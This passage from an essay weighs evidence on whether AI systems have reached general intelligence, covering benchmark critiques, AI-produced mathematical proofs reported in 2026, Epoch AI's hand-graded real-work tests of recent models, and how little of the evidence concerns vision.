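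In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Gary Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro argue that even success on many benchmarks is not enough to show general intelligence, because benchmarks isolate narrow skills and developers can train for them. They also doubt that similar behaviour reflects similar abilities. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and then did the same with new ones. Marcus and his colleagues say this does not imply abstraction or flexible reasoning. In a recent study, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but remained confident where people withheld judgement because the evidence was mixed.

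*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) also argues that recent audits seriously undermine benchmark scores as evidence of general abilities. It also makes a much stronger claim, that artificial general intelligence is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems such an intelligence would have to reproduce. The criticism of benchmarks can be correct even if the stronger claim is false.

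A shorter reply, *Turing cycles*, questions whether "human-level intelligence" refers to one thing. If it is a set of related abilities, models may have it in one sense and lack it in another. This answer fits their uneven results better than a plain yes or no.

### Proofs without an answer key

Marcus and his colleagues were unimpressed by AI solutions to some of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems. They cited Terence Tao's view that these mostly showed an ability to search and recombine existing techniques. A paper quoted in Leiter Reports supports them, reporting that some of the supposedly new solutions were already in the literature and that the right expert could easily have found the others. The AI solutions date from early 2026 or before.

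Later results are much harder to explain as recall. *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (The New York Times, 2026) and *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) report that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the size of the problem. An internal Claude model found the core of a faster method without human input, and OpenAI's refutation came with a computer-checked proof.

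No training text could have contained the answer, because nobody had it, and many published results even assumed the opposite. A system that had only learned exam material could not have produced the answer, so this is the kind of evidence that the worked example required. It also goes well beyond the expert tier that Chen and colleagues relied on in February, and in mathematics it arguably reaches the superhuman tier.

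Success in mathematics still doesn't establish breadth. Mathematics suits AI systems unusually well because a program can check every step of a formal proof, both in training and afterwards. Published successes also leave out how many problems the systems failed to solve. The effort involved can also be enormous. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

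New proofs can also build heavily on human ideas. After OpenAI's AI proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined, a committee of outside experts accepted the proof but complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026) that it did not properly credit earlier work. Human mathematicians also rely on earlier work, so this does not make the proof an echo like Jones's chess.

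These proofs make it more likely that some AI systems have an important part of general intelligence. They are much weaker evidence that exam scores are a good way to detect it, because the evidence comes from the proofs rather than from the scores. Some of the systems were also internal models, so their achievements cannot simply be combined with the exam results of a different, publicly available model.

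### Real work at Epoch AI

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

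The 17-point gap counts against relying on benchmarks, because an employer who had only the index would have expected the two models to do about equally well. The tasks came from one organisation, so the gap might be different elsewhere, but the result supports the premise that a score measures performance on a particular sample of questions.

Failure to meet the employee standard is weaker evidence against Chen and colleagues' view, because most people would also fail to do a specialist researcher's job, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues object to commercial standards, such as perfect reliability, that are stricter for AI than for individual people.

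How the models failed is more informative. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These are weaknesses of judgement, which an exam with an answer key hardly tests. They may also explain why AI can settle a famous mathematical problem but fall short at ordinary research. A system can use a proof checker to find out that its first attempt is wrong, but it has to find the flaws in a research report on its own.

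### How much of the evidence concerns vision

Very little of the evidence in this debate depends on images. Conversation and proofs are text, and most olympiad problems can be given as text. Epoch's overall scores do not separate reading a chart from interpreting it.

The *Nature* article prompted one exchange in Leiter Reports about pictures. A reader described a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked models to draw a possum and label its body parts. They drew the animal well but placed the labels almost at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot. Another reader, who works in computer vision, thought this was probably because developers had added the visual parts to a finished language model, and expected a fix within one to three years. The exchange predates GPT-6, and it concerns drawing at least as much as seeing.

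Chen and colleagues don't need visual evidence for their case, because general intelligence does not require sight. But evidence from conversation and proofs doesn't show how well a model reads diagrams.
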